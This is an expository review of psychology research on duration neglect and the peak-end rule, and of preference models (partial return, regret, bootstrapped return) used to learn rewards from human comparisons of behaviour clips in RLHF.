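In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) tested whether the length of an experience matters apart from how its moments feel. They showed 32 students short, plotless films, some pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and some unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a full version and a version about a third as long. The students moved a slider to show how they felt while watching, then marked on a 100-millimetre line how much pleasure or displeasure they had felt overall.

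The long versions of the unpleasant films scored 65 on average, compared with 55 for the short ones. For the pleasant films, the scores were 53 and 50. The ten-point difference came from viewers' feelings during the unpleasant films, which got worse as the films went on. After controlling for the peak and the end, Fredrickson and Kahneman found almost no remaining correlation between duration and the overall rating: −0.02 for unpleasant films and 0.06 for pleasant ones. They call this duration neglect. The long version of a film of waves on a beach scored lower than the short one, 45 compared with 51, although viewers' average feelings stayed positive throughout.

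Some students in this study may have thought the question was about how strong their feelings were, in which case an average is the right answer. The cold-water study avoids this problem because the students chose which experience to repeat.

Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The patients rated their pain every minute. In early data from 101 patients, which Fredrickson and Kahneman summarise, the procedure lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes predicted patients' judgments well, immediately afterwards and a month later, but duration did not. The full study, published in 1996, covered 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients whose doctors broke up their kidney stones with shock waves. Again, judgments of total pain closely followed the pain at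 its peak and in the last three minutes.

Such correlations can't show what would happen if a doctor made the ending milder. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) therefore randomly assigned 682 patients to either the usual procedure or one extended by leaving the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end. On average, patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as slightly less unpleasant.

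### Preferences about order and spacing

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, found that people don't value a sequence as the sum of its parts, even when the whole sequence is laid out in front of them and memory plays no part. People often want things to improve over time. In a 1991 survey by Loewenstein and Sicherman, 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Both salaries pay the same total, but the falling one pays more of it early, when the recipient could invest it.

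A sum can represent a preference for improvement, such as the preference for the rising salary, by giving more weight to later years. A preference for spreading good things out is harder to represent with a sum. Loewenstein and Prelec's model, as *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* describes it, starts with the accumulated utility of the outcomes and adds one term for improvement and another for spreading.

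Suppose someone can go to a concert on the first or second of three weekends. If the third weekend is free, they might choose the second so that they can look forward to the concert. If they already have another concert on the third weekend, they might choose the first to space the two out. In each case, the third weekend is the same whichever they choose, so it couldn't affect the choice if they were adding up the separate values of the weekends.

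The preference for improvement may arise because people get used to what they have, so that a salary of $25,000 feels better after $24,000 than after $26,000. If so, the value of a series of salaries might still be the sum of the feelings they produce, but not the sum of a fixed reward for each salary. This matters for reward learning, which usually assigns rewards to states and actions rather than to feelings.

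In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely notes that much psychological research assumes, at least implicitly, that how good an experience seems overall rises and falls with how good its parts seem. Ariely and Carmon argued in 2000 that people instead summarise an experience by a few features of its overall pattern, such as whether it gets better or worse over time. They called these features gestalt characteristics.

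Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) found a "James Dean effect" in judgments of whole lives, as described by Mah and Bernstein (2019) in *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults*. People rated a fictional life that ended early on a very happy note as more desirable than the same life with five additional years that were pleasant but less happy. Summing value over time would favour the longer life if the extra years had any positive value of their own.

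### How well the peak-end rule holds up

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 effect sizes from earlier research. The correlation between peak-end scores and overall judgments was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.66. Duration had essentially no effect. The peak-end score predicted judgments better than the experience's trend, variability or first moment did.

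However, the simple average of all moments predicted judgments about as well as the peak-end score. The average and the sum always rank episodes of equal length the same way. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence that people neglect duration, but much weaker evidence that they don't add up moments when durations are equal. The peak and the end are also part of the average and tend to rise and fall with it, so they would predict judgments to some extent even if people weighted every moment equally.

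In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) separated these influences in everyday life. For four weeks, 1,889 people reported their happiness several times a day, and at the end they made an overall judgment. The average of these reports explained 45.7% of the variation in agreement with "In general, I feel happy". Adding the happiest and the last moment raised this to 48.1%. Both moments were statistically significant predictors, but their standardised weights were about 0.13 each, compared with 0.52 for the average.

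The effect also depended on how the question was worded. When Scharbert and colleagues asked people to estimate their average response over the four weeks, neither the happiest moment nor the last one had a significant effect beyond the average. Across three versions of the question and three ways of defining peaks and ends (as moments, days or weeks), 10 of 18 effects were significant.

The peak-end rule has also failed a direct replication. In a 2008 study, children who received a chocolate bar and then bubblegum were less satisfied than children who received only the chocolate. Mah and Bernstein repeated the study with similar small gifts and larger samples, totalling 988 people across three experiments. In the largest, satisfaction on a seven-point scale averaged 5.72 for a Mars bar, 4.53 for a lollipop and 5.76 for a Mars bar followed by a lollipop. The pair should have scored about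 5.1 under the peak-end rule and clearly more than the Mars bar alone under a sum. Adding the lollipop made practically no difference, which fits neither rule. People may have judged the gift by its best part, or the scale may have been too coarse. Receiving two sweets in quick succession is also barely an extended experience.

*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews evidence that peaks and ends predict judgments less well after three to seven weeks, when people rely more on general knowledge about the event. In three national samples, the duration-weighted average best predicted how people judged a whole day, and they largely ignored how it ended. Kahneman and colleagues expect duration to matter when an experience is much longer or shorter than people anticipated. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that drawing attention to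 time could also reduce duration neglect.

### Is the pattern a mistake?

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin tried to establish how people should value an extended experience in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). They distinguish momentary utility, which is how good or bad each moment feels, from remembered utility, which is how the person evaluates the experience afterwards. They give three conditions for the total value of an experience:

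- Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, doesn't change the total.
- Making a moment better never makes the total worse.
- Replacing one part with a part that is better on its own makes the total better.

Under these conditions, the total ranks experiences by a sum over time, in which each moment's value depends only on how it feels. Pain of 8 may count for more than twice as much as pain of 4, but when a pain occurs doesn't change how much it counts. Effects such as fatigue or dread must already be part of how each moment feels. If remembered utility then ranks two experiences differently from this sum, the remembered ranking is wrong.

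The peak-end rule violates even the first condition. If five painless minutes follow the ratings 2, 5, 8, the series becomes 2, 5, 8, 0 and its score falls from 8 to 4. Under this rule, the badness of an experience depends on when someone declares it over, which is hard to defend as a considered view about pain.

The third condition is more controversial, because it amounts to the independence between steps that the previous section described. Someone who cares about order or endings for their own sake rejects it, so the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. They can also point out that memory errors can't explain a preference for a rising salary, since people can see both salary plans when they choose. Philosophers also debate whether the shape of a life matters apart from the total of its good and bad moments.

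One way to tell a mistake from a preference is to ask whether people would stand by the choice once they understood it. The cold-water choice does poorly on this test. After comparing the durations, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense," and none of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students trusted a misleading memory. People could well stand by a preference for a rising salary after reflection, because they can give reasons for it, such as avoiding the disappointment of a pay cut.

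A good memory can bring pleasure later, and a defender of the sum can include that pleasure in the total. Thirty seconds of mild pain might then be worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues don't think this was the students' motive, but they see a dilemma for medicine. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet patients who have experienced both versions of a procedure would tend to choose the longer one again. The researchers leave open which preference a doctor should respect.

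### From feelings to behaviour

People show the same pattern when they judge discomfort they didn't feel themselves. The participants who read the drilling-noise ratings were judging a stranger's discomfort. In the colonoscopy study, the doctor and nurse rated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's ratings, and they too gave most weight to the worst and last moments and ignored duration.

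But all these observers were judging how someone felt. A person who compares two clips of a robot is usually judging how well it acts, and may care about skill, risk or progress towards a goal. None of these experiments measured how people combine such judgments over time. They make it unsafe to assume that people add up the value of each moment, but they don't show that people judge robot clips by the peak-end rule.

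The usual set-up also differs in ways that could weaken the effects. The clips in a pair are usually equally long, so duration neglect can't change which one a person prefers. They last only seconds, and the person knows in advance that they will have to judge them, so they can evaluate each clip while watching. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, studied this kind of evaluation with sequences of seven numbers. When 88 people had to both value and recall each sequence, most relied at least partly on a running average, and only a few relied on recalled numbers alone. Since the instructions said that a sequence was worth its average, the experiment can't show whether people would otherwise have added up the numbers.

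The end of a clip may matter for reasons unrelated to memory. The last second can show that a robot succeeded in putting a cup safely on the table or, if the clip stops while the robot is reaching for the cup, suggest what will happen next. A person who gives extra weight to that second may be making a sensible inference about the robot's future behaviour.

The influence of the last moment also depends on whether the viewer thinks of it as an ending. In a 1991 study that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, Fredrickson had people talk to a new acquaintance over several hours. Those who believed the conversations were over for good judged the whole relationship largely by how they had felt in the last one. This link disappeared among those who expected to meet again on another day. Software often cuts clips at arbitrary points, so two people could weight the same final second differently, depending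 on whether they think the robot has finished.

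## Do people compare behaviour by the reward earned or by the quality of the decisions?

If a clip stops while a robot is reaching for a cup, the viewer has to guess what happens next. The partial-return model leaves out that guess, but two rival models account for the future. The regret model scores a clip by the quality of its decisions, and the bootstrapped-return model adds the viewer's estimate of what will follow.

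### Scoring a clip by its mistakes

Knox and colleagues build the regret model from V, the return an agent could still earn from a state if it acted as well as possible. Suppose chance plays no part, and a step starts in state s, earns reward r and ends in state s′. Its regret is:

regret(step) = V(s) − [r + V(s′)]

V(s) is the best return available before the step. The bracket contains the reward the agent received plus the best return still available afterwards. The difference is what the step threw away, which is zero for a perfect step. When we add up the steps of a segment, the intermediate values cancel and leave:

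regret(segment) = V(start) − partial return − V(end)

The regret model puts this quantity into the logistic formula, with the sign reversed because less regret is better:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

Suppose the delivery robot, which gets −1 per move, is ten moves from its destination, so that V(start) is −10. One clip shows it making two moves towards the destination and another shows it making two moves away:

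| Clip | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards | −10 | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| Two moves away | −10 | −2 | −12 | 4 |

Each wrong move loses 2 points, one for the move itself and one for the move needed to undo it. The partial-return model gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred, while the regret model gives the first clip a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98.

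The start of a clip matters as well as its end. Knox and colleagues describe a car that speeds towards a brick wall in a clip that stops just before the crash, and a second car that is about to crash when its clip starts but escapes with only a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clips, so partial return favours the first car, whereas regret favours the second because it did as well as it could from a bad starting position.

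Chance complicates the formula. A good decision can turn out badly, and the formula above would then count the bad luck as a mistake. Knox and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of luck from each step. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The regret of a step becomes V(s) − Q(s, a), which compares the best action with the chosen one before anyone knows the outcome. Its negative is the optimal advantage, A*(s, a). For a whole segment:

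regret(segment) = −[A*(s₀, a₀) + A*(s₁, a₁) + …]

Every segment of optimal actions now has zero regret, however unlucky it was, and every other segment has positive regret.

In some comparisons the choice of model makes no difference. Suppose chance plays no part, and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Then V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero, so the difference in regret is just the difference in partial return. The models disagree mainly about segments cut from the middle of a task, which are the kind people usually see.

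Regret is also a sum over steps. The optimal advantage depends only on the current state and action, so someone who chooses by regret has an additive preference, with advantages in place of rewards. The regret model is therefore no better than partial return at representing the owner who wants matching shutters. The two models differ in which number people are assumed to add up. A wall built across the street can leave the reward for a move unchanged, but it changes the move's advantage if it blocks the way to the destination.

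### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues used a simple computer game to test the two models on people. A van moves around a 10 × 10 grid, one square at a time. It earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. It loses 1 point on an ordinary road square and 2 on a brick one. Some squares also hold a coin, which adds 1 point, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1.

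The participants, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, learned these rewards as sums of money and practised driving the van. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, most three moves long. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell. Knox and colleagues could calculate every clip's partial return and regret because they had taught the rewards themselves. They designed the map so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was not, which made the test harder for the regret model.

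Knox and colleagues discarded the answers of 93 of the 143 people. Fifty-eight had done poorly on a quiz about the rules, and the other 35 had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences.

To compare the models, the researchers fitted a single number for each, the scale of the rewards, which sets how noisy the choices are. They fitted it on nine-tenths of the data and measured the cross-entropy loss on the rest, repeating this for each tenth. The last column below converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the answer people chose (a geometric mean):

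| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Free weights on V(start), partial return and V(end) | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model predicts people's answers better than the partial-return model, but neither predicts individual answers well. This may be partly because Knox and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, and few of these are easy cases. They also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer to the models, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this improved none of the models.

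With the weight on partial return set to 1, the model with free weights had a weight of 0.94 on V(end) and −0.53 on V(start). The partial-return model requires both of these to be 0, while the regret model requires 1 and −1. The participants therefore cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about the rewards in it, but they adjusted for where it began only about half as much as the regret model requires. The weight of −0.53 is about midway between regret and a simpler score that ignores the starting position.

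Knox and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on the logistic formula. They took pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, either −1 or −2, and looked at how the value of the van's position changed from the start of each clip to its end. In both groups, this change had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with people's choices. Partial return can't explain the correlation, because the difference in partial return was constant within each group.

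### From the choices to a driving policy

The researchers next hid the true rewards and had a program infer them from the choices. This is harder with the regret formula, because regret depends on the best policy, which changes with each set of rewards the program tests. As a shortcut, Knox and colleagues prepared 70 policies in advance, each optimal for some randomly chosen rewards, and calculated how often each policy would run into coins, brick roads, sheep and so on from every square. Multiplying these counts by a candidate set of rewards gives each policy's return, and the highest return approximates V. They left out any policy that was optimal for the true rewards, so that the program didn't start with the answer.

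When the program had about 18 to 90 preferences to learn from, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both formulas always succeeded, although regret usually scored slightly higher. When the learned rewards were tried on 100 other maps, the two formulas did about equally well for some amounts of data, and regret did better for the rest.

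These results include data that Knox and colleagues collected specifically to help the partial-return model. With only the 1,437 preferences from the first round, the regret formula scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7, on a scale where 1 is optimal driving and 0 is random driving. In that round, the van made the same number of moves before stopping in both clips of a pair, so the partial-return formula couldn't be used to work out whether an extra move lost or earned points. A second round fixed this by adding clips in which the van finished early. The −12.7 therefore reflects what can be learned from the first-round pairs using that formula, and is poor evidence about how people choose.

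The experiment covered one deterministic task, with rewards set by the researchers. People told to maximise a van's profits may judge its driving differently from people who decide for themselves what counts as a good backflip. The researchers also discarded nearly two-thirds of the participants, which limits the result to people who understood the game well. This matters because the regret model depends on viewers who can recognise good decisions.

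Later experiments by overlapping teams found the same pattern in new participants. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) mainly tried to change how people choose, but they also ran control groups who were only asked "Which path do you prefer?" In two groups playing the delivery game, participants' choices matched the clip with less regret 68.8% and 69.9% of the time, and the clip with the higher partial return 53.7% and 54.8% of the time. In a spaceship game with different rewards, the figures were 72.9% for regret and 60.0% for partial return. The delivery game's instructions had shown participants the van's running score, which is its partial return, so any influence from the training probably favoured the partial-return model.

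Each of these groups had only nine or ten people. Both clips in a pair started from the same square, so V(start) cancelled out and the regret model made the same predictions as a score that adds V(end) to the partial return. The results strengthen the evidence that people care about where a clip leaves the agent, but they can't show whether people also correct for where it began, an element of the regret model that the first experiment only partly supported.

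The wording of the question matters too. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked another group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", partial return matched 65.2% of choices instead of 54.8%. People can evidently judge a clip in more than one way, so regret's better fit describes how they tend to judge when nobody tells them how.

### When luck separates decisions from outcomes

In the delivery game, a good decision always leads to a good result. When chance affects the result, people could judge behaviour by either the decision or the result. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the deterministic formula for regret can describe preferences about outcomes, while the general formula describes preferences about decisions.

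Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the outcome-based version as a model in its own right, which they call change in expected return:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

Without chance, this is simply regret with the sign reversed. To see how the two come apart, suppose the delivery robot is ten moves from its destination, at the mouth of a one-way tunnel. Entering costs one move. The robot then comes out either 2 or 20 moves from the destination, with equal probability. The tunnel is a bad bet, because it leaves an average of 11 moves to go after the one already spent, a total of 12 instead of 10. Three one-step clips score as follows:

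| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot walks one square closer | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot takes the tunnel and is lucky | −1 | +7 | 2 |
| Robot takes the tunnel and is unlucky | −1 | −11 | 2 |

The clips have the same partial return. The lucky tunnel clip ranks first by change in expected return, while the walk ranks first by regret, with the two tunnel clips tied as equally bad. Averaged over its two outcomes, the tunnel's change in expected return is (7 − 11) / 2 = −2, which is the negative of its regret.

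Both kinds of judgment are useful to a system that learns from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that judging by outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judging by decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. A system that treats a judgment of the outcome as a judgment of the decision could learn to gamble because a viewer was pleased with a win.

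Nobody has yet established whether people by default compare behaviour by the reward earned or by the quality of the decisions. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on how researchers train and question them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery game and tried two new questions, each on ten people. They intended "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgments based on regret, and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage judgments based on change in expected return. Neither question moved choices significantly towards the intended model. The second moved them significantly towards regret instead, which suggests that the researchers couldn't yet predict how people would interpret such a question.

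### When the viewer is wrong about the world

Comparing behaviour by regret also requires viewers to know what the best decisions are. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this is often unrealistic, since people build AI systems partly to help with decisions they can't make well themselves. If viewers have false beliefs about the environment, a system that assumes they choose by regret can mistake those beliefs for goals.

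Their main example is a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Suppose it stands on the second square of a row of eight, with the treasure on the eighth, and each move costs 1 point. In clip A it moves one square to the left, and in clip B it moves two squares to the right. Anyone who knows the row ends in walls will think B is better. But a viewer may believe the row wraps around, as in some video games, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. This viewer will think the robot ends clip A one move from the treasure.

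Now suppose the viewer judges by regret, and the learning program's model includes the walls and assumes that the viewer knows about them too. The viewer treats a move towards the left wall as an excellent decision. To explain this, the program has to infer a large reward on the left, so it will train the robot to push against the wall.

Marklund and Van Roy propose that people choose by bootstrapped return instead:

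bootstrapped return = partial return + W(end)

W(end) is the viewer's own estimate of the return from the last state onward. Unlike V, it doesn't have to be correct or assume perfect play. In the example it gives:

| Viewer's belief | Clip A | Clip B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The row ends in walls | −1 − 7 = −8 | −2 − 4 = −6 | 0.12 |
| The row wraps around | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 | 0.98 |

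Under the partial-return model, both viewers would choose A with probability 0.73, because it contains one fewer move. Under the bootstrapped-return model, the reward is −1 per move for both viewers, but they choose differently because their estimates differ.

The program is given neither the rewards nor the estimates, so it fits both to the viewers' choices. It can separate them because a reward counts at every step, while an estimate counts only in the state where a clip ends. If viewers liked the left edge for its own sake, they would also favour clips in which the robot visits it and moves on, but if they like it only because they think the treasure is close, the edge makes a clip more attractive only when the clip ends there. When both clips in a pair end in the same state, the estimates cancel and the choice depends only on the rewards.

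### What the theorem guarantees

Marklund and Van Roy derive their model from two axioms. The first is that some Markov reward represents what the person wants over the long run, so that given two gambles over endless trajectories, the person prefers the one with the higher expected total reward. Marklund and Van Roy assume this, while Bowling and colleagues derived it from more basic axioms.

The second axiom connects these long-run wishes to choices between clips. It assumes that the viewer imagines how the agent will behave and the environment will respond after a clip ends. The viewer prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the first clip with its imagined continuation to the second with its own. The imagined future may be completely wrong, but it must settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. As stated, the axiom excludes someone who thinks a crash would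 wreck the robot for good while a safe run would let it keep working. Marklund and Van Roy relax the requirement by adding fictitious states to the model, which also lets it cover people who ignore the future and judge by partial return alone.

These axioms imply that some combination of a reward and an estimate for each state reproduces all the person's choices between clips, and that in every such combination the reward also ranks the long-run gambles as the person would. A program that finds any such combination can therefore discard the estimates and keep the reward. The person's beliefs affect this reward only by adding the same constant at every step, which changes no ranking when trajectories are endless.

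They tried the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to go to one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there. One believed that the walls were solid and the other that the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward from both sets of choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from their 50 participants, whose grid was four times as large. The program learned more slowly when the estimates were large compared with the rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same state.

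Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when people choose by one model and the program assumes another. The table shows whether the program can generally learn a reward that matches the person's goals, given unlimited choices of the right kind:

| The person chooses by | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
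| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the alternatives in every row, mainly because it includes partial return as the special case where all the estimates are zero. This makes it the safest assumption when data are unlimited. With only a few hundred comparisons, the extra estimates could be a disadvantage, since the program has to learn a second number for every state. If people with false beliefs judge by regret, none of the three assumptions will recover their goals.

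The argument contains no data from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left bootstrapped return to future work. The closest test is in the delivery study, where Knox and colleagues also tried learning from the human choices with partial return plus V(end). Regret did as well or better for every amount of data. But that test used the true optimal values instead of the participants' own estimates, and the participants had learned how the game worked. It therefore doesn't address the main advantage of bootstrapped return, that it tolerates false beliefs. A direct test would teach two groups different rules about the same environment, such as whether the grid wraps around, and check whether a program infers the same reward from both groups' choices.

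### Expectations that look like memory

If viewers think ahead, their choices can seem to depend on history even when their rewards don't. Suppose a viewer cares only about how soon a robot reaches its goal. A clip that ends with the robot on a square beside the goal will look better than one in which it passes through that square and wanders off, because in the first clip the robot seems about to arrive. If a program explains these choices only by the rewards inside the clips, the square will seem to be worth more at the end of a clip than in the middle, as if its reward depended on the steps around it. Bootstrapped return explains the same choices by giving the square a fixed reward and adding an estimate of future reward only at the end of the clip.

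The earlier steps in a clip can also change what a viewer expects to happen next. Two clips might end with the robot on the same square, five moves from the goal, after it moved steadily in one and turned back several times in the other. The viewer might expect the steady robot to need 5 more moves and the erratic one 15. The viewer's estimates of future reward then differ by 10 points because of the clips' histories, although every move still subtracts 1 point. The basic bootstrapped-return model can't represent this, because its estimate depends only on the last state. Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension in which viewers are unsure how the environment works and learn about it from the clip. A similar extension could cover what viewers learn about the robot.

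A program that lets the reward depend on the whole clip, for instance with a transformer network, could fit these choices well and still be wrong about what the viewer wants. It might reward steady movement for its own sake and so train the robot to move steadily even where a detour would be faster. In the delivery study, the effect of V(end) on people's choices counts against the partial-return model, but a Markov reward combined with ordinary foresight would produce the same effect, so the effect is not evidence that the participants' rewards depended on history.

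Showing viewers what happens next can separate the two explanations. If viewers see both robots reach the goal after five more moves, those who care only about arrival time should have no preference between the clips. A viewer who still prefers the steady robot must care about how it got there. The same applies to the shutter owner, who has nothing left to predict once the robot has finished painting.

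## What goes wrong when the partial-return model is fitted to people who do not follow it?

People often judge a clip by where it leads, but most learning programs still use the partial-return model, which treats people as adding up the rewards inside the clip. The model has weaknesses even when people follow it exactly, and some of these make the mismatch worse.

### What perfect answers leave out

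Knox and colleagues ask what a program could learn from unlimited comparisons that cover every pair of segments of a given length. They call a preference model identifiable if every reward function that fits those comparisons best has the same optimal policies as the person's true reward. They prove that partial return can fail to be identifiable in several ways.

Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5, so the agent should play safe. Someone who judges by partial return and never makes a mistake will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, with either prize, so their comparisons contain no information about which action is best.

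A program could in principle tell a prize of 11 from a prize of 9 by counting how often people mistakenly choose the safe clip over the winning one. Under the logistic formula, they do this about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. This method works only if the errors follow a logistic curve.

A similar problem arises without any gambling. Suppose the delivery robot can reach its destination in one move through a toll gate, losing 10 points, or in two moves along side streets, losing 4 points per move. The side streets are better, with a total loss of 8 points. If each side-street move loses 6 points instead, the total is 12 and the toll gate is better. But when clips are one move long, a person who makes no mistakes prefers a side-street move to the toll gate in both cases. Longer clips would settle this example, but for any fixed clip length,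 Knox and colleagues can construct a task with a detour too long to fit in a clip.

The undetermined zero point of the rewards causes more trouble in practice. Adding 2 to every reward fits comparisons of equal-length segments just as well, whether or not people make mistakes, but it turns the robot's −1 per move into +1 per move. The robot earns more the longer it stays out, so its best policy is never to make the delivery. This can't happen if every episode has the same length, because the constant raises every policy's return equally. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers often fix the length of their episodes.

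One-step segments also carry no information about the discount factor, γ. Suppose one action earns 1 point and ends the task, while another earns nothing now and 2 points on the next step. Waiting is better only if γ is above 0.5. One-step comparisons show only that 2 points are better than 1 and 1 is better than none.

The regret model passes the test because people who choose by regret rank segments made up entirely of optimal actions above all others. In the gamble with a prize of 11, for instance, they rank both gambling clips above the safe one, even the clip in which the agent loses. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, which is enough to determine the optimal policies. The proof works for any error curve, as long as people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time.

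This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model assumes that the person already knows the best action in every state. The person's answers therefore reveal the best actions as well as the goal. The result also guarantees only that the optimal policies are correct, while Skalse and Abate require the correct ordering of all policies.

### When an advantage passes for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when people choose by regret but the model fitted to their choices is partial return. Both models add up one number per step, so fitting produces the numbers that best match the choices. If people add up optimal advantages, the fitted numbers will approximate those advantages, and the designer will mistake them for rewards.

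Every move the delivery robot makes has a true reward of −1, but the program will learn numbers close to the advantages, which are 0 for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away.

If the model learned the advantages exactly, treating them as rewards would do little harm. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the highest possible total is 0, and only policies that always choose a best action reach it. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor.

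Advantages can even make learning easier. With the true reward, an agent has to discover that a move now will save time ten moves later, whereas the advantage already reflects that saving. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, including when the advantages were estimated from 100,000 simulated preferences. In fact, the agent needs no reinforcement learning, since it can just pick the action with the highest advantage in each state.

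The trouble comes from the arbitrary constant, which can be added to every estimated advantage without changing the fit to comparisons of equal-length clips. Suppose it makes all the robot's estimates 1.5 too high. A move towards the destination then gets 1.5 and a move away gets −0.5. If the robot treats these numbers as rewards, it can step back and forth forever, gaining 1 point with every pair of moves. It still drives to its destination if it instead picks the move with the highest number in each state, because the constant doesn't change which number is highest.

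The researchers compared these two ways of using the estimates in 1,080 runs, covering 90 small grid worlds and up to 1,000 simulated preferences per run. Performance differed in only 75 runs. The difference depended on whether the agent could find a loop, a path back to where it started, with a positive total. If it can, it avoids ending the task, which is right for a patrol but wrong for a delivery that needs to be completed. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to end the task, which is right for the delivery but wrong for the patrol. This rule correctly predicted which method did better in 73 of the 75 runs, and both methods were close to optimal in the other two. But the researchers don't know what makes the loops in a given task positive or negative, so a designer can't rely on the loops having the sign the task needs.

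One remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with the reward for those extra steps fixed at 0. This gives the program a zero point to measure from. In 30 grid worlds, adding these clips moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

These findings may explain why the partial-return formula has worked so well despite describing people poorly. However, a program that followed the regret formula generated the preferences in all these tests. In the delivery study, real people corrected only partly for a clip's starting position, so a program fitted to their choices would learn something between a reward and an advantage. The guarantee for exact advantages would then not apply.

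Even exact advantages can fail when the environment changes, because they depend on the environment as well as the goal. Suppose someone builds a wall across the robot's usual street. With a reward of −1 per move and 0 at the destination, the robot can plan a new route. But if its reward is the old advantages, it still gets 0 each time it tries to drive into the wall and −2 each time it moves away, so its best policy is to keep pushing against the wall.

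### Conversation as a one-step problem

The same paper reinterprets how developers trained language models such as ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2. Raters compared single responses, each of which counted as one step. Training then maximised the learned score of each response as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If the score is a reward, a discount factor of 0 is hard to justify, because many conversations have several turns and comparisons of one-step segments give no information about the discount factor.

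Suppose a user asks a vague question. The assistant can guess what the user means, which earns 5 points now and 1 point on the next turn, when it has to start again. Or it can ask for clarification, which earns 1 point now and 8 points on the next turn. Asking earns 9 points in total, and guessing earns 6. But if raters judge only the immediate reward, they will prefer the guess, and one-step training will teach the assistant to guess.

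If raters judge by regret instead, they prefer the question, which has an advantage of 0, to the guess, which has an advantage of −3. The advantages already include the effect of the next turn, so the assistant can choose the response with the higher score. One-step training is then correct for any discount factor, and the developers wouldn't need to change their code.

This shows only that the practice would make sense if raters thought ahead. The paper has no data on whether they do, and a rater who sees two responses side by side may well prefer the one that looks like an answer. The argument also concerns whole responses and doesn't explain how to divide a response's score among its tokens.

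### Methods built on other models

If people choose by regret, a program can learn a policy without first learning a reward. Hejna and colleagues introduced a method for this, contrastive preference learning, in 2023. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* explains that the method relies on a link between the optimal advantage and the optimal policy. For an agent that chooses with some randomness, an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the optimal policy. The program can therefore replace the advantages in the preference formula with its own action probabilities.

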